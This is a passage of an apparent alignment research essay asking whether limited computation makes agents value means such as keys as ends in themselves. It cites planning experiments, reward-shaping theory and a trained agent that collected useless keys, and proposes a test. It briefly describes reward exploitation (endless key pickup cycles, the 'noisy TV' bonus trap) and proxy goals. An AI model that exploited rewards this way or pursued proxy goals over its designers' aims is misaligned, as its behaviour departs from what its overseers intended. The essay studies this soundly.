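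Suppose $P$ is 1,000 units, and building a search procedure uses 100 of them but adds the equivalent of 20 to each task. With 4 tasks, search lowers each task's total from 250 to 245, but with 100 tasks it raises the total from 10 to 29. The model assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If some means are useful for all the tasks, the network has to learn their value only once. It might therefore store the value of those shared means and use search to plan the details of each task.

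Training may also produce proxies first for a reason unrelated to saving computation. It usually improves a network through small changes, each of which has to help given what the network can already do. Knowing what the key is for doesn't help a network that can't yet predict how to get it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that networks may become good at pursuing proxies before they learn how those proxies serve the final goal, which they may never learn.

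### A value or something else

An agent that acts without searching doesn't need to store a value, because a policy can be enough, as it was for MuZero in most tasks. But a planner that stops early needs some way to compare the situations it has reached. It could keep a separate value for each goal. If a means helps with almost every goal, though, those values will be nearly equal, and training that favors simple networks may produce a network that keeps a single value.

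Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested whether limited planners do better when they value something besides the designer's goal, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer wanted it to eat as many as possible. The bird could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching a worm could take eight. The researchers let the bird's own reward include a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. Such actions matter to the designer only because they help the bird find food.

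The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all. It also couldn't help a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because that bird could already find the best route to any worm. It helped birds between these extremes a lot. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further ahead.

In a second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached it. With the best mixture of rewards, it ate 0.0745 worms per step, but without the exploration bonus it ate almost none. A bird that also kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153 per step. Valuing exploration can therefore make up for poor memory as well as for short planning.

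But a limited planner doesn't always need new goals. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), the same researchers show that if a planner's only fault is limited depth, accurate values for the situations where its search ends work just as well as the best possible change to its rewards. Using an end value $L(s)$ is equivalent to replacing the reward $R$ with

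$$R_L(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - L(s) + \gamma L(s').$$

Over a plan of $H$ steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, leaving $\gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0)$. Every plan starts from the same situation, so the added terms affect the choice only through the value of the last situation, $L(s_H)$.

Suppose $L$ is 10 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Picking up the key then earns 10 and putting it down loses 10, so doing both repeatedly gains nothing. If the agent instead earned 10 for every pickup and lost nothing for putting the key down, it could collect unlimited reward by repeating the cycle. Bonuses used in practice can cause similar trouble. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar situations stays by a source that keeps producing random new ones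 and neglects its task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give criteria under which the harm from such bonuses is bounded.

An outdated end value can still mislead a planner, but it doesn't make the agent want the key for its own sake. Searching far enough removes the error. If the agent instead received a plain bonus for keys, more search would only make it better at collecting them.

Some planners also make errors within the search, for instance by sampling only a few possible outcomes. Sorg and colleagues found that changing the rewards can then work better than even the best end values, because changed rewards can correct errors at every step. So limited computation can favor a real change of goals, but a short planning depth alone is not enough.

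### Replacing a stored value with a calculation

An agent that stores a value might later stop using it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues this about curiosity. People enjoy finding things out for its own sake, which helps them learn. An AI system could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be. A system that started out with a drive like curiosity might replace it with this calculation to avoid wasting time on useless puzzles. The essay allows that language models may end up valuing some means as ends, as people do.

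This alternative still involves caching, because the system stores a policy. In the essay's example, a system learns from past cases to investigate strange noises every time, but to investigate discolored patches of ground only when that takes little effort. The example is a good objection to the claim that agents must cache values, but it doesn't show that they can avoid caching altogether.

An agent also has to notice that a cached value is wrong before replacing it. If the agent uses its cached values to decide whether to plan, it may miss the error, as happened when the rooms became worthless.

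### Evidence from trained agents

Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that closely resembles the example of the key. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers tested it with more keys than boxes, it skilfully collected many keys, most of which were no longer useful.

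The agent behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves, but this may be unrelated to limited computation. When keys are scarce, an agent that values keys and one that values open boxes will both collect every key they can, so training did little to favor one over the other. The 2026 studies that added world models to trained policies don't settle the question either, because they changed how much the agents planned only after training had ended.

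A direct test would vary both the computation available in training and the training tasks. Experimenters could train copies of one agent with little or ample computation per decision. For some copies the key would always be useful. For others it would sometimes be useless, which an agent could tell only by working through a map. The experimenters would then put every copy in new buildings where the map shows that the key is useless. The two explanations predict:

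| Training | If limited computation is the cause | If correlation with reward is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Little computation, key always useful | fetches the key | fetches the key |
| Little computation, key sometimes useless | fetches the key | leaves the key |
| Ample computation, key always useful | leaves the key | fetches the key |
| Ample computation, key sometimes useless | leaves the key | leaves the key |

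The second row assumes that working through the map takes more computation than those copies have. If they had enough, then under either explanation they should learn to leave the key.

### Unavoidable, favored or forced

Under weak assumptions, an agent must cache something. If its actions have consequences further ahead than it can search, it needs the results of earlier learning to do better than it would by ignoring those consequences or guessing. These results could be policies, subgoals or facts, and don't have to be instrumental values.

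Limited computation favors caching instrumental value in particular only if several further conditions hold. The means must recur often enough, and with similar enough worth, to save more computation than caching takes. Recomputing that worth must be a greater disadvantage to the agent than errors in the stored value, which is most likely when the connection between the means and the goal is long or hard to discover. The agent must also need to compare the means with alternatives, since otherwise a policy would be enough. If training produces the cache, it must be sensitive to the computation saved and include few cases where the stored value misleads the agent. These conditions are demanding, but some existing systems seem to meet them. For example, a chess program's value network stores the worth of having a queen because the search usually can't reach the end of the game.

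The claim that limited computation forces agents to cache instrumental value is much stronger. Proving it would require showing that no program within the agent's budget could do as well by other means, such as storing what the key opens and working out the key's value when needed. A proof might be possible for a narrow class of agents. For example, if a planner can search only two steps, has no stored policy and can keep just one number per situation, it needs a number for having the key whenever the rooms are three steps away. For agents in general, Hubinger and colleagues suggest only that there might be pressure towards proxies in complex environments. A single agent that stored only facts about its means, and performed as well within the same budget as one that cached value, would refute the stronger claim for its environment.
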